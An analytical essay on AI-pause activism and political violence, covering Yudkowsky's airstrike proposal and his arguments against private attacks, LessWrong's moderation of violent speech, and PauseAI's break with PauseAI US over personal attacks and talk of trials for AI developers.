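Opponents of AI regulation have accused Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, of wanting to bomb data centres. He did write in 2023 that governments should be prepared to destroy a data centre by airstrike under certain conditions, but he has also argued at length that nobody should attack an AI company or the people who run it. Whether these views are consistent matters to the campaign groups, because several of them want bans that governments would have to enforce.

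### The TIME article of March 2023

Yudkowsky published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* in TIME on 29 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute had just asked AI labs, in an open letter, to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky thought a short pause was better than none, but he did not sign the letter, because he thought learning to build a superintelligence safely could easily take thirty years.

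He called instead for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as better algorithms made training more efficient.

The sentence about airstrikes concerns a country that stays outside this agreement. If intelligence services found such a country building a cluster, Yudkowsky wanted governments to fear war less than a violation of the ban, and to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He was addressing governments that had already agreed to close their own clusters.

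In the next, more alarming passage, Yudkowsky wanted diplomats to state explicitly that preventing extinction from AI took priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that the allied nuclear powers would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to stop large training runs. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that he was asking readers to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his own policy might cause. Yudkowsky did rank extinction from AI as worse than nuclear war, but the headline goes further than he did, since he proposed accepting a risk of nuclear war rather than choosing one.

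### His clarifications

On 30 March 2023, the day after the article appeared, Yudkowsky replied to people who said he had called for violence. He agreed that force backs every law, because people who defy it go to jail and guards may shoot them if they try to escape. He also said that sanctions to uphold a treaty may starve families. He said he had been frank about this so that honest opponents could argue that his proposal was not worth the harm it could cause. But he insisted on an "important distinction between lawful force and unlawful force". For example, he thinks laws against building new housing are wrong, but he does not endorse shooting a city councillor who enforces them.

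He also wrote that lawful force is not always good and unlawful force is not always bad, and that "you can make a case for John Brown", the American abolitionist who led an armed raid in 1859 to start a slave revolt. Few people would condemn every slave revolt in history, but his position is less absolute than that of PauseAI, which calls violence fundamentally unacceptable.

On 31 March Yudkowsky said he had never proposed using nuclear weapons against a country that refused to join the treaty. He meant that the signatories should be willing to strike a data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He accepted that treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them and that striking a non-signatory would be "extraordinary", but he cited Israel's 1981 attack on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. He did not expect governments to adopt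 the plan.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in April 2026, after the attack on Sam Altman's home. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026), he said TIME had given him one day to write the article, but he thought he had worded the sentence carefully. He called "bombing datacenters" a fabricated quotation. When he challenged people who used it, they would say the difference was unimportant, and he would answer, "If it is worth it to you to lie about, it must be important."

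Yudkowsky also called "nuking datacenters" a fabrication. This claim is weaker because, although the phrase is not his, his critics did not invent the connection with nuclear weapons. A reader quoted a spoken remark in which he had imagined a treaty between the United States and China that involved the use of nuclear weapons. Another comment gave his later response, in which he said that he had been speaking off the cuff, did not endorse the idea as policy, and wished to "recant and apologize for that phrasing and example".

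### The argument for lawful force and against private attacks

Yudkowsky's 2026 essay contains the fullest version of his argument. In outline it goes like this:

1. A superintelligence built in one country could kill people in every other country, so a ban has to work everywhere.
2. No single person, company or building is essential to AI development. If an attacker stopped one of them, the chips and the researchers would go elsewhere.
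3. A private attack therefore cannot prevent the disaster, and it frightens the public and costs the campaign support.
4. States acting together could stop development everywhere, if they controlled the chips and reliably enforced the ban.
5. In a well-run state, force comes from a short list of known authorities whose rules people can learn in advance and avoid breaking. Nobody can predict private violence or avoid it by obeying a rule.
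6. People who want to prevent extinction should therefore support enforcement by states and reject private attacks.

The claim that attacks don't work and the claim that lawful force is different each give a reason to oppose attacks, even without the other. If attacks don't work, a firebombing is pointless regardless of what anyone thinks about state authority. Someone who values predictable law has a reason to oppose a firebombing even if it would slow AI down.

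Yudkowsky supports the second step with examples. If Demis Hassabis decided to close Google DeepMind, which he heads, Google would replace him. If Google's founders ended its AI research, the researchers would join other companies. Nvidia can sell every AI chip it makes, so if one customer disappeared, others would buy its share. Yudkowsky contrasts this with campaigns where partial success is worth something, such as opposition to coal, where blocking one power station makes the world slightly cooler. He argues that shutting down 5 percent of AI research would only make everybody die slightly later.

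A delay could still be valuable if governments used it to agree on a treaty. One reader pointed out that violence that doesn't help at all differs from violence that helps less than peaceful work would. Yudkowsky's case against an attack that caused a few months' delay depends on his further claim that violence makes the treaty less likely. He says statistics show that nonviolent movements succeed more often, especially in countries with functioning police, but he cites no study in the essay.

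A 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues pooled experiments in which people read news articles about peaceful or violent protests and then rated their support for the protesters' cause. Peaceful protests raised support by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a modest but clear effect. Violent protests lowered it by 0.04 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.12, so it is unclear whether violence reduced support. These results are decent evidence for protesting peacefully but much weaker evidence that violence backfires. Reading about a protest in a laboratory is also very different from hearing that someone has tried to burn down a man's house.

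Readers also challenged the argument's last part, about states. One agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that only states can provide it. He argued that Parliament's force in the English Civil War was legitimate because Parliament kept to rules that the king was breaking. Many governments also use force capriciously. Yudkowsky had partly allowed for this by limiting his claim to a "high-functioning ideal state" and by saying that laws can be terribly unjust even when people know how to avoid punishment. But a worldwide ban would need the cooperation of governments that are far from that ideal.

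### Is an airstrike any better because it comes with a warning?

An airstrike on a working data centre would probably kill people. Yudkowsky acknowledges that his proposal rests on force, and says it would be beneath his dignity to pretend otherwise. He defends it by saying that governments would announce the rule in advance so that they never had to use a missile. If North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he would have diplomats tell the country that it was terrifying the United States and China, and that they would destroy the data centre with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, since it presumably knows how that would end.

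This is also his reason for speaking so bluntly. He says wars have started because one side did not understand what would make the other fight, and he gives the German invasion of Poland in 1939 as an example. In his account, Hitler read Britain's polite diplomatic language as conciliatory. A reader corrected him, saying that Hitler had relied on his foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, who was convinced that the British were bluffing. If so, plain wording might not have helped much, because Hitler did not believe the threat. A country that thinks fears of superintelligence are exaggerated might not believe this threat either.

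The chance to comply would also protect some people better than others. A government that receives an ultimatum can shut down its data centre, but that choice isn't open to a cleaner on the night shift there, or to a family in Seoul who might die in nuclear retaliation. By Yudkowsky's account, ordinary people can accept lawful force because they can learn the rules and stay safe by obeying them. Advance notice would let the cleaner stay at home, but the family could do very little to protect itself. Many civilians are in the family's position in most wars, including ones that many people consider just.

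On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the movement, one commenter said that attacking a country that had never signed the treaty was not treaty enforcement. Another replied that a country that openly flouted the Biological Weapons Convention might also face military action, whether or not it had signed, and that diplomacy and sanctions would come first. A third mentioned Israel's strikes on nuclear facilities in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, neither of which led to a war. A user called Jason noted under *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* that in both cases a nuclear power attacked a country without nuclear weapons. The precedents are therefore of little use in judging the bombing of a data centre in China, which another commenter called suicidal.

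The same commenter thought the plan made sense for someone who was 99 percent sure of doom, but was "absolutely insane" for people who put the chance below 20 percent. Much of the disagreement over state force depends on how likely people think doom is. Someone who thinks Yudkowsky's policy is reckless can still accept that it is meant for governments, and that voters and allies could debate it before anyone fired a missile.

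### Would someone who is nearly certain of extinction respect the line?

A person may understand the difference between a treaty and a firebomb and still decide that it doesn't matter when extinction is at stake. A version of this reasoning appeared in 2023 on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded, in a discussion of his TIME article. One commenter, having just argued that nonviolence generally works better, wrote that violence "may be rational" for somebody who expected AI to improve very suddenly and thought doom likely.

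Yudkowsky replies that desperation doesn't change what works. Killing puppies won't cure a child's terminal cancer, he says, whether the parent is 10 percent or 99.9 percent sure of the diagnosis. He asks people who doubt this whether they would conclude that AI had stopped forever if they read tomorrow that police had arrested him for attacking an AI company's headquarters. He adds that people in 1945 who expected nuclear proliferation to end in war built an international system to limit the spread of the weapons, rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines to prove that they meant it.

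The headquarters example is persuasive, but the puppy example is less so. As one reader said, hardly anyone thinks that puppies cause cancer, whereas Altman does have some influence on AI. A would-be attacker may reason that removing him would gain time, or that a frightening crime would make other executives hesitate. He may also want to send a message. A commenter quoted the criminal complaint against Daniel Moreno-Gama, in which a document attributed to him says that he must "lead by example" because he was advocating crimes to others. Saying that Altman is replaceable does not address this motive, because it does not depend on Altman's absence. Such a person needs to hear that the message will repel the people he wants to persuade.

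Yudkowsky has another reply for young people who see themselves as humanity's defenders. He writes that some supporters of faster AI development taunted those who fear extinction for not being violent, both before and after the attacks on Altman. He argues that they would not do this if they thought violence would slow AI down, so the taunts are a sign that violence helps their side. The advice not to let an opponent goad you is good, but the taunts are weak evidence about what works, because people who post them on social media are not necessarily careful strategists. Some may just think their opponents are hypocrites. Yudkowsky also says the taunters are a few bad apples.

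Yudkowsky's emphasis on what works troubled some readers who agreed with him. If the main reason not to commit terrorism is that it would fail, they asked, would he support it if it succeeded? He replied on social media that he had not claimed that, and linked to his older essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, which argues that people who think they have found a good reason to do something terrible are usually fooling themselves. In the 2026 essay, he deliberately leaves out the moral reply because, he says, some readers would find it unconvincing, while "It would not work" is an answer for everybody.

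In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Zvi Mowshowitz defends this emphasis on whether violence works. He writes that people concentrate on that question because the answer is less obvious, while nearly everyone already agrees that violence is immoral. He thinks it is crazy to treat someone as guilty for not giving the right reason unprompted. This is fair to Yudkowsky, who plainly thinks it would be wrong to kill Altman. But the rare person who does not already agree that violence is immoral is the one most likely to throw a firebomb, so it is worth adding a sentence on the moral reason.

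Neither reason may be enough for people with a severe mental illness. Yudkowsky says that leaders should ask their followers to behave, and do, but can't be expected to succeed every time given how common mental illness is. He also rejects the idea that people should stop criticising AI companies because a disturbed person might react violently. He is right that public debate could not survive such a rule. It would silence journalists and former employees as well as people who predict extinction.

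### What he and others said after the April 2026 attack

Yudkowsky ended the 2026 essay by including Altman among the people he wants to save. He wrote that Altman should have to fear force only from his country, state, county and city, as before, and only if he broke the law. The law Yudkowsky has in mind would forbid everyone on Earth to build a superintelligence. Beyond that, he wanted Altman to have "no fear of violence", nor of "fire in the night". The passage is a fairly exact summary of Yudkowsky's view, which rejects the attack and asks for state force against Altman if he defies a ban.

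In the essay Yudkowsky also describes the draft treaty that MIRI has published. Countries would gather the expensive chips that companies need to train and run large AIs into a limited number of data centres, and would allow their use only under international supervision. MIRI favoured technical research on making AI safe for years before it put law first, and in 2021 Yudkowsky was still arguing with people who hoped to solve the problem through policy. He later said that he was still not very optimistic about policy, but that there was "just nothing else left". He seems to oppose violence because it would discredit the one approach he has left, though giving up on most of the others might seem to make him more likely to condone it.

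Nate Soares, MIRI's president and Yudkowsky's coauthor on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also wrote a long statement about the violence, and Mowshowitz recommended the statement to his readers.

The Future of Life Institute responded on the day of the attack. In *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026), Anthony Aguirre first expressed relief that nobody was hurt and sympathy for Altman and his family. He called the attack a "despicable and utterly indefensible act" and urged the police to hold the attacker fully accountable.

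An AI safety advocate gave a longer explanation on LessWrong. The writer had phoned AI companies in 2025 to warn their security teams about Sam Kirchner, which fits Stop AI's claim that the companies received warnings. The writer condemns the firebombing and argues that terrorism would backfire by helping critics discredit the movement and giving governments an excuse to crack down on dissent. Governments might also start to treat AI as a matter of national security, which would make public oversight and international cooperation much harder. This last point links violence directly to the failure of the treaty, a link missing from Yudkowsky's argument about delay.

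According to this advocate, Stop AI had an explicit policy of nonviolence from the start. The advocate admits that the Chenoweth research its members liked to cite is about movements for independence or regime change, and that it is unclear how well the findings apply to a campaign for a narrower policy.

Stop AI's published proposal is vague about whether violence against property counts as violence, but in the same essay the advocate says that Stop AI counts it. If so, the imaginary volunteer with the power cable could not call her plan nonviolent at Stop AI. The advocate favours this broad definition partly because attacks on property can escalate, since the law often lets owners use proportionate force to defend what they own. Arson can also kill people whom the arsonist did not expect to find inside. Graffiti would not count, because it involves no real force. This definition is sensible,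 but newcomers to Stop AI should not have to find it in somebody else's essay.

The advocate suspects that movements usually turn violent because their members have been violently oppressed, and only rarely because of their beliefs. But the essay also gives a counterexample: people who bombed abortion clinics said they were preventing the murder of unborn children. Like people who fear AI, they believed that lives were at stake and that the law had failed to protect them. Yudkowsky's argument against violence applies to AI but would not apply to abortion, because it depends on partial success being worthless. He thinks closing one AI company saves nobody, whereas he gives a state-level abortion ban as a case in which partial success does count.

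One commenter thought the advocate was too glib in calling the danger from AI "simply a fact, not a radical or violent ideology". Members of dangerous movements also regard their central beliefs as facts. The commenter did not consider the pause campaign currently dangerous, but wanted its supporters to treat the attack as a warning and find better arguments.

The AI Daily Brief's *AI Populism Turns Violent* (2026) looked for causes outside the debate about extinction. It described the attacks as the start of a larger problem, in which economic hardship leads to resentment of inequality and then to political violence. The theory doesn't fit Moreno-Gama's case very well, because the document attributed to him was about extinction. But if it is right about future attackers, they may never read Yudkowsky's arguments about treaties.

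### Should a forum allow people to argue for violence?

LessWrong is an obvious place for people worried about AI to find others who share their concern, so its rules on discussing violence matter. In December 2012 Yudkowsky proposed letting its moderators delete posts that advocated violence against identifiable people. The site's present policy is more permissive. Samin, in *There should be a discussion about LW's policy* (2026), objected to this policy after a user posted a comment that Samin read as a call for violence over AI. The user said he had always been violent and seemed to be writing under his real name. Other readers heavily downvoted the comment, but it stayed on the site, and a friend of Samin's reported the user to the FBI.

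Samin first described LessWrong's policy as allowing even specific calls for violence. Oliver Habryka, who heads moderation there, corrected this, saying the only general rule he had set was that people may advocate violence in general terms against fairly large groups. If somebody announced a plan to firebomb a company's office the next day and invited others to join, he would very likely delete the comment and report it to the police. He decides other cases individually and finds the American legal test useful, which treats speech as illegal incitement when it calls for imminent violence and is likely to succeed. Moderators had also stopped the user in this case from sending private messages, which Samin had not known.

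Habryka thinks open argument deters violence better than deletion does. Someone considering a terrible act can post about it and see the replies and negative votes, but if they meet only silence, they may decide that others secretly agree. A LessWrong developer, jimrandomh, shares that worry and fears that visible censorship would make the community look more sympathetic to violence than it is. He is not much concerned that anyone will persuade LessWrong's readers to commit violence, because the arguments against it are strong and many people are eager to make them.

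A forum's moderation policy affects how far an outsider can trust its users' public rejections of violence. If moderators delete every post in favour of an attack, a page of condemnations reveals little about what users think. The condemnations are somewhat better evidence if users are free to disagree and hundreds vote down the posts that favour an attack.

But Samin pointed out that the test is weaker than it looks. Whatever the rules were, hardly anyone would defend a firebombing under a traceable name, because it could bring a visit from the police and would embarrass the whole community. LessWrong also automatically limits how often users can post if their recent contributions have been voted down. A newcomer who argues for violence may therefore be able to post once but not answer the replies, which makes it harder to change his mind. Samin suggested that an anonymous survey of established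 users would better show what they believe.

Samin mainly feared that violent people would find one another. A man who posts a threat with his contact details may persuade none of the site's regular readers but still hear from a stranger who wants to help. Samin would let people debate when violence is justified in general, but would delete calls for specific attacks. Users could still ask why an attack on an executive would be wrong and get a proper answer. This rule also seems better than judging each case individually, since moderators could apply it quickly and users would know about it in advance.

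Deleting a post can also destroy evidence. Jimrandomh compares demands for deletion to demands that police destroy their body camera footage. PauseAI had this problem with Moreno-Gama's messages. A forum can avoid it by hiding a dangerous post from the public and keeping the original in a moderation log that the police can see. Samin proposed this for LessWrong, and it would work just as well on a campaign group's Discord server.

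## PauseAI's break with PauseAI US

By about 1 September 2026, PauseAI's supporters were discussing an email in which its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, announced that PauseAI no longer endorsed the leaders of PauseAI US. Fournes previously ran PauseAI's French chapter and before that worked as a machine learning engineer, according to PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*. He could not expel Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, because it is a separate organisation, but he could say publicly that she did not speak for PauseAI. He said he withdrew the endorsement because he considered the way she talked about people who work on AI incompatible with nonviolence.

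### Actions and character

Fournes wrote that PauseAI supports pointing out harmful actions but condemns attacks on people's character, because "the problem is their actions" and PauseAI does not "make humans the problem". He called attacks on character "not aligned with our fundamental commitment to nonviolence", in principle and in their results. He also wrote that the movement would not win by vilifying people it was trying to bring into negotiations.

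In late 2025, the researcher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic, although he thought that companies like it had a significant chance of destroying humanity's future. Elmore publicly responded "Sellout", as *Foom* magazine's interviewer recalled in *The moral critic of the AI industry*. Fournes's rule would allow a campaigner to say that Carlsmith was helping a dangerous company and ought to resign, but not to call him a sellout, because that is a claim about his character and motives. Criticism of someone's actions is often hard to separate from criticism of their character. "Reckless", for example, can describe a decision or the person who made it.

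Fournes's reading of nonviolence had precedent at PauseAI. The group's code for protesters already bans verbal aggression under the heading "Nonviolence", and after the attack on Sam Altman's home PauseAI called personal attacks unethical. But PauseAI's *Code of Conduct* for the whole community bans name-calling and singling people out for ridicule under "Exclusionary or harmful conduct", and covers threats under a different heading. PauseAI could therefore have objected to Elmore's language as disrespectful without mentioning violence.

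### Elmore's case for condemning people

Elmore does not seem to have published a direct reply in the first days after the email. She posted a piece about courage on her blog on 26 August and an interview with the AI critic Gary Marcus on 5 September, but presented neither as an answer to PauseAI. She had already made her case for "callouts", her word for condemning people publicly by name, in two June posts. She introduced the first by saying that to hesitate to correct people building dangerous AI "would be to sell out the entire world for their comfort". In the second, she said everyone she had called out had already made "a conscious deal with the devil" by siding with an AI company.

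Elmore put it more simply on X: "It's wrong to work for the AI companies and it's wrong to defend them." She added that there was no right way to deliver this criticism, because people were doing wrong and therefore did not want to hear it. People do complain about a critic's tone to avoid answering the criticism. But if every complaint about tone is a sign of guilt, nobody can tell her that she has been unfair, even the people she has treated unfairly.

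She defended the practice at length to the podcast host Liron Shapira in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. Shapira belongs to PauseAI US and agrees with many of her criticisms, but he thought people deserved the benefit of the doubt in public. "Absolutely not," she replied. "The benefit of the doubt is what the AI industry depends on." She put the chance of disaster at 50 to 60 percent and thought critics who waited to be certain about somebody's conduct might wait until it was too late.

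Elmore also told Shapira that she was willing to "speculate" about motives more than the norms of debate allow. She hopes this will make the person she is criticising, who alone knows whether she has guessed right, introspect, and lead some of his supporters to leave him. Shapira thought a guess about somebody's motives should at least be labelled as a guess. This seems right, and it would be easy for her to do. Readers can check whether a researcher has joined Anthropic but not whether he did it for status, and if she is wrong about his motive, they may stop trusting her about the rest.

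The interviewer on PBS's *Connections with Evan Dawson* described her style more kindly, introducing her as someone who thinks "too many people are too polite" about the danger. The *Foom* interviewer had felt some sympathy for Carlsmith's anguished explanation until he read her response, which he found "clarifying" whether or not one agreed with her.

PauseAI US seems at least as strict as PauseAI about anything that hints at violence, but much less strict about insults. It has volunteers sign a promise of nonviolence and checks their placards. Elmore told Shapira that Daniel Moreno-Gama, the man accused of attacking Altman's home, might have tried to join her organisation's Discord server and been refused because his username included the word "jihadist", though she was only guessing that he had tried.

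### Is contempt a kind of violence?

People find it easier to hurt someone they think is evil than someone they think is mistaken, so a campaigner who tells frightened young people that AI researchers are monsters may make an attack more likely, even if she would be horrified by one. This is probably the best reason to treat character attacks as a nonviolence issue, and it must have seemed more pressing after April 2026.

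The idea also has a history in the nonviolent tradition. The King Center, the Atlanta institution that preserves Martin Luther King's legacy, has argued that rhetoric that diminishes people's humanity makes conflicts worse. It applied this even to Democrats calling Republicans "weird", a standard that would also rule out calling someone a "sellout".

When a critic linked the pause movement's rhetoric to the firebombing, Elmore replied that falsely portraying her as a violent revolutionary could inspire somebody to hurt her. She also told Shapira that she had received some frightening comments. She may only have been applying the critic's reasoning to the critic's own words. But if she believes that words about a person can put that person in danger, she has a reason to be careful about what she says about AI researchers too, though she could fairly answer that her accusations are true and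 the one against her was false.

Neither side has produced much evidence on whether contempt for AI company employees leads to attacks. Even if it does, contempt would be a cause of violence rather than violence itself, just as serving alcohol makes fights more likely but isn't assault. *You can't trust violence* counts an act as violence only if it involves force, and an insult doesn't meet that definition.

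Several readers of the email thought the wide definition was absurd. They argued that people judge character constantly and could hardly cooperate otherwise. If Altman promises to stop when his systems become dangerous, politicians have to decide, mostly from his past behaviour, whether he will keep his word. It would be strange for a rule to let campaigners list his broken promises but not conclude that he was untrustworthy.

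One reader suggested that organisations should stick to observations and leave judgements to individuals. An organisation could report that OpenAI's board was supposed to be able to dismiss the chief executive, and that Altman stayed after it tried to dismiss him. This division is sensible because members rarely agree about anyone's inner life and an organisation's opinion tends to become a party line. But it would not protect PauseAI US, because Elmore has written that her tweets "do represent the worldview" her organisation is trying to express.

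Another reader thought the problem was inaccuracy. If PauseAI US exaggerated the risks of present-day AI, people would tell it to correct its facts, and nobody would say it had broken a promise of nonviolence. Unfair remarks about people can be corrected in the same way, without restricting fair ones.

Fournes's practical argument is that contempt drives away people the movement needs. One British volunteer said they had been wary of joining PauseAI's UK chapter because they assumed that PauseAI endorsed Elmore's approach. Researchers inside the companies may also be useful to the movement, since they could write papers for campaigners to take to politicians, but they are less likely to help people who call them evil. Elmore believes that callouts bring in donations and recruits, according to one critic's summary of her argument, and that an angry confrontation can be the first step towards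 changing somebody's mind. Both may be right about the people they hear from, because the volunteers she attracts are likely to write to her, while those she puts off are more likely to complain to PauseAI.

Some readers thought the movement could use both styles. They were thinking of the radical flank effect, in which a movement's more extreme part changes how people see its moderate part. Harsh condemnation might make PauseAI's polite requests look reasonable. But a moderate organisation benefits only if the public can tell it apart from the extreme one, which is difficult when both are called PauseAI.

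The wide definition could hurt Elmore's reputation, and PauseAI ought to take that seriously. Someone who reads that PauseAI dropped her over "nonviolence", a few months after a man allegedly tried to burn down Altman's house, may well assume that she had encouraged something similar. The definition is also bad for PauseAI. If calling someone a "sellout" and throwing a firebomb both breach the same commitment, people learn very little about what somebody did from hearing that they breached it. PauseAI could avoid this by calling the rule against insults a rule about respect, which is already a promise in its code for protesters, and keeping "nonviolence" for force and threats.

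It is possible to disagree with Fournes's definition and still support his decision. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that in PauseAI's place he would be "frantic to sever ties" and would probably change the organisation's name to do it. He said he was not endorsing every paragraph of the email.

### "Nuremberg trials" for AI developers

The hardest example in the discussion came from Elmore's own blog. In *Holly's basilisk*, she imagines a "warning shot", an AI disaster bad enough to make the world agree to a pause but small enough for humanity to survive, and asks what would then happen to the people responsible. They would probably say that building a superintelligence had not been illegal, and she points out that the defendants at Nuremberg said something similar. The category of "crimes against humanity" was new then, and the world might create another. She suggests "the Berkeley trials, perhaps"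 and tells AI developers that they are "probably going to jail" after a warning shot.

The title refers to Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future superintelligence tortures people who did not help to build it. Elmore had noticed that some people in AI feared missing out if superintelligence arrived, but not what would happen to them if the world stopped it. They assumed a pause would be the kind, safe outcome, and she wanted them to imagine it as defendants in court.

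One reader argued that demanding Nuremberg trials that would cover even the safety researchers at AI companies amounted to calling for violence by the state. Another strongly disagreed. He said that a person who calls for a trial is asking a court to decide whether anyone deserves punishment, and is promising to accept the verdict. In his view, societies invented trials so that people would not have to settle grievances themselves, and if a promise of nonviolence forbade anyone to ask for a prosecution, victims could only forgive or take revenge.

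This is convincing as a defence of criminal trials in general. The laws that Stop AI and MIRI want against superintelligence would be pointless if no court could convict anybody.

But one participant described Nuremberg as an extraordinary tribunal that the victors set up to execute their enemies under laws made after the event. He mentioned Julius Streicher, a newspaper publisher hanged for crimes against humanity because of his antisemitic propaganda. Someone who merely writes in favour of advanced AI might feel that the comparison was aimed at him. The defender of trials replied that Nuremberg was remarkably restrained for its time, since the British had considered shooting the leading Nazis without trial, and that it put very few people to death. That number is small relative to the whole Nazi leadership, but an AI researcher imagining himself as a defendant would probably look at the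 main trial, where 12 of the 22 defendants were sentenced to death.

Elmore told Shapira that she was not advocating executions and that she wanted an international process that considered everyone who had been harmed, "not vigilante justice". She thought it would be just to jail people who had knowingly put others at such risk, but that it might be wiser to let some of them off in exchange for help making AI safe. She said she cared about punishment only as far as it helped prevent the disaster.

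The dispute about retroactive law is harder to settle. The United States Constitution forbids punishing people for acts that were legal at the time. The defender of trials said repeatedly that he did not want to change this. He wanted prosecutors to use existing law, such as reckless endangerment, and would accept an acquittal. His proposal is milder than Elmore's, since she dismisses the "no crime without a law" defence in her post and suggests that the world would find a way around it. His arguments support a trial under today's statutes much better than they support the Berkeley trials.

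Yudkowsky's case for lawful force also fits the milder version better, because it depends on people being able to learn the rules in advance. An engineer who obeys every law in 2026 and is imprisoned in 2030 under a new one could not have known the rule when he acted. A retroactive tribunal would still be very different from a mob, because it would have judges, evidence and the possibility of acquittal. But it would lack advance notice, which is one of the main things that make state force more acceptable than a private attack.

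A separate objection, which applies whether or not trials are violent, is that AI researchers who expect prison after a pause have a personal reason to fight it. Opponents are more likely to give up if they can do so safely. Elmore wants the prospect of prison to frighten researchers into resigning now. This might work on someone who has just received a job offer from Anthropic. It is less likely to work on someone who has already spent six years there and can't undo them, unless Elmore makes her offer of leniency much more prominent than a remark in a two-hour interview. Shapira preferred to pass a law and punish only those who broke it afterwards.

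Two comments under Elmore's post suggest how differently people read it. One reader was content for AI developers to go unpunished if they paused soon enough, and wanted an international tribunal only after a catastrophe. Another wrote that accidentally killing 120 children was acceptable in a war against true evil, "like Iran. or like AI". That may have been a sick joke, and Elmore had written about those deaths with horror, but the comment would not reassure someone worried about talk of Nazis and evil.

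On balance, calling for criminal trials is not calling for violence in the sense that matters to these groups, because it means asking public courts to act, and nobody has to attack anyone in the meantime. But comparing living people to Nazis can sound like a threat, even when the speaker means a trial in court. A volunteer who brought a sign reading "Nuremberg trials for AI bosses" to a PauseAI US protest would put the organisers in a difficult position.

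### A funder's rule about violent speech

A commenter in the same discussion blamed the email partly on money. The commenter said the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a major source of grants for AI safety, had refused to fund PauseAI because the fund had stopped supporting all advocacy and anything that resembled "calls for violence". The fund's definition supposedly covered even jokes in which a fictional character advocates violence. The commenter thought this had made PauseAI paranoid about upsetting big donors.

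This claim is second-hand. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute between 10 and 20 million dollars from the investor Jaan Tallinn in its 2025 round. Its call for applications has rules on deadlines, eligibility and the selection process, but none on violent speech. The fund might have set such a condition in Tallinn's separate guidance on priorities, in a later round or in private correspondence with PauseAI. The quoted detail about fictional characters is unusually specific for something made up, but the commenter could have been quoting from memory.

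Elmore (2024), in *AMA PauseAI US needs money*, told potential donors that she had been "caught off-guard by receiving nothing" in the fund's main round. The fund had previously given her organisation, PauseAI US, several speculation grants, which are smaller early awards that make an applicant eligible for that round. The fund's process had therefore sent money to a pause group until at least 2024, so if the commenter is right, the ban came later or was never complete.

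If the condition exists, it could strengthen a group's commitment to nonviolence in practice. Leaders who might lose a large grant over one ugly post have a reason to train their moderators, answer complaints quickly and act against popular members they would rather leave alone. A rule in a grant agreement can also outlast the people who believed in it, so a new chief executive who cares less about nonviolence than Fournes does would still have to explain a violent joke to the funder.

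The same condition makes it harder to know what the leaders believe. Suppose one group bans violent jokes because its organisers think they are dangerous, and another bans them only to keep its grant. As long as the money keeps coming, both will delete the same posts and publish the same statements. An outsider could tell them apart only if the funder dropped the condition or a group had to choose between its principles and its income. Deleting a joke is also much easier than deciding whether a quiet volunteer is dangerous, so a rule about fictional characters might distract organisers from more serious matters.

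It isn't clear that money explains PauseAI's break with Elmore. If the fund really refuses to support any advocacy, disowning her wouldn't help PauseAI get its money, since PauseAI would still be an advocacy group. Other donors might be more flexible, and some readers said that big funders disliked PauseAI US and avoided PauseAI because of the shared name. A group in that position could sincerely object to Elmore's conduct and also need the money. But the email made the commenter who told the story about the fund think less of PauseAI, which is some evidence against the idea that Fournes was only trying to please people.

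### The two organisations since

PauseAI's website used to describe the organization as having grown into "a network with national organizations like PauseAI US", each running its own campaigns while PauseAI coordinated them globally. PauseAI had begun to distinguish itself from PauseAI US before the email, or at about the same time. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, an appeal for support, da Rui and Fournes noted near the top that PauseAI US was "a distinct entity with a different leadership team and approach".

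Some readers of that appeal wanted more than a one-sentence disclaimer: a fuller account of how closely the two groups had worked together in the early days, particularly because PauseAI was asking for money. Others doubted that any disclaimer could work, since each group's actions would affect the other's reputation until one of them changed its name.

The confusion also causes practical problems for volunteers. In *Best way to start a local group*, a past PauseAI volunteer describes applying to open a local chapter and realising only afterwards that the application had gone to PauseAI US. More than a month later, the volunteer had received no reply and did not know whether to keep waiting or start an American chapter of PauseAI instead. A journalist reading one of Elmore's posts could also confuse the two groups.

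Fournes told supporters that he looked forward to building more with them, "including those of you based in the US", so PauseAI evidently does not plan to leave US organising to Elmore. One reader proposed a bargain in which Elmore would give up the PauseAI name and start a group with a more combative name. There is no public report that either side has accepted the idea, that either organisation has changed its name, or that the two have reconciled. Elmore still campaigns as the head of PauseAI US, and Americans who want to join "PauseAI" still have two organisations to choose from.

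## What outsiders can conclude from these commitments

Nobody outside PauseAI or Stop AI can observe directly whether their leaders mean what they say about violence. But a journalist, a donor or a new volunteer can look for evidence, and six tests cover most of it:

1. Did the group or person rule out violence before the incident? A rule from 2024 cannot be a reaction to an arrest in 2026.
2. Does the commitment name the acts it forbids? "We are nonviolent" leaves members to argue about glued locks and power cables.
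3. Does it give moral reasons as well as tactical ones? A tactical reason has no hold on somebody who is convinced that a particular attack would work.
4. Did anyone enforce it at a cost? Banning a stranger from a chat server is easy, but expelling a founder is not.
5. Did the group tell the police, or the people who might be in danger?
6. Can anyone outside the group check the answers?

A group can fail a test for an innocent reason. It may never have had a violent member to expel, or it may be too new to have written anything down. A sincere group can also write a vague rule, which mostly hurts its own volunteers because they have to guess what it forbids.

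### Why a costly act counts for more than a condemnation

A costly signal is an act that supports a stated commitment because an insincere group would be unlikely to pay its price. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a way to work out how far such an act should change a reader's mind:

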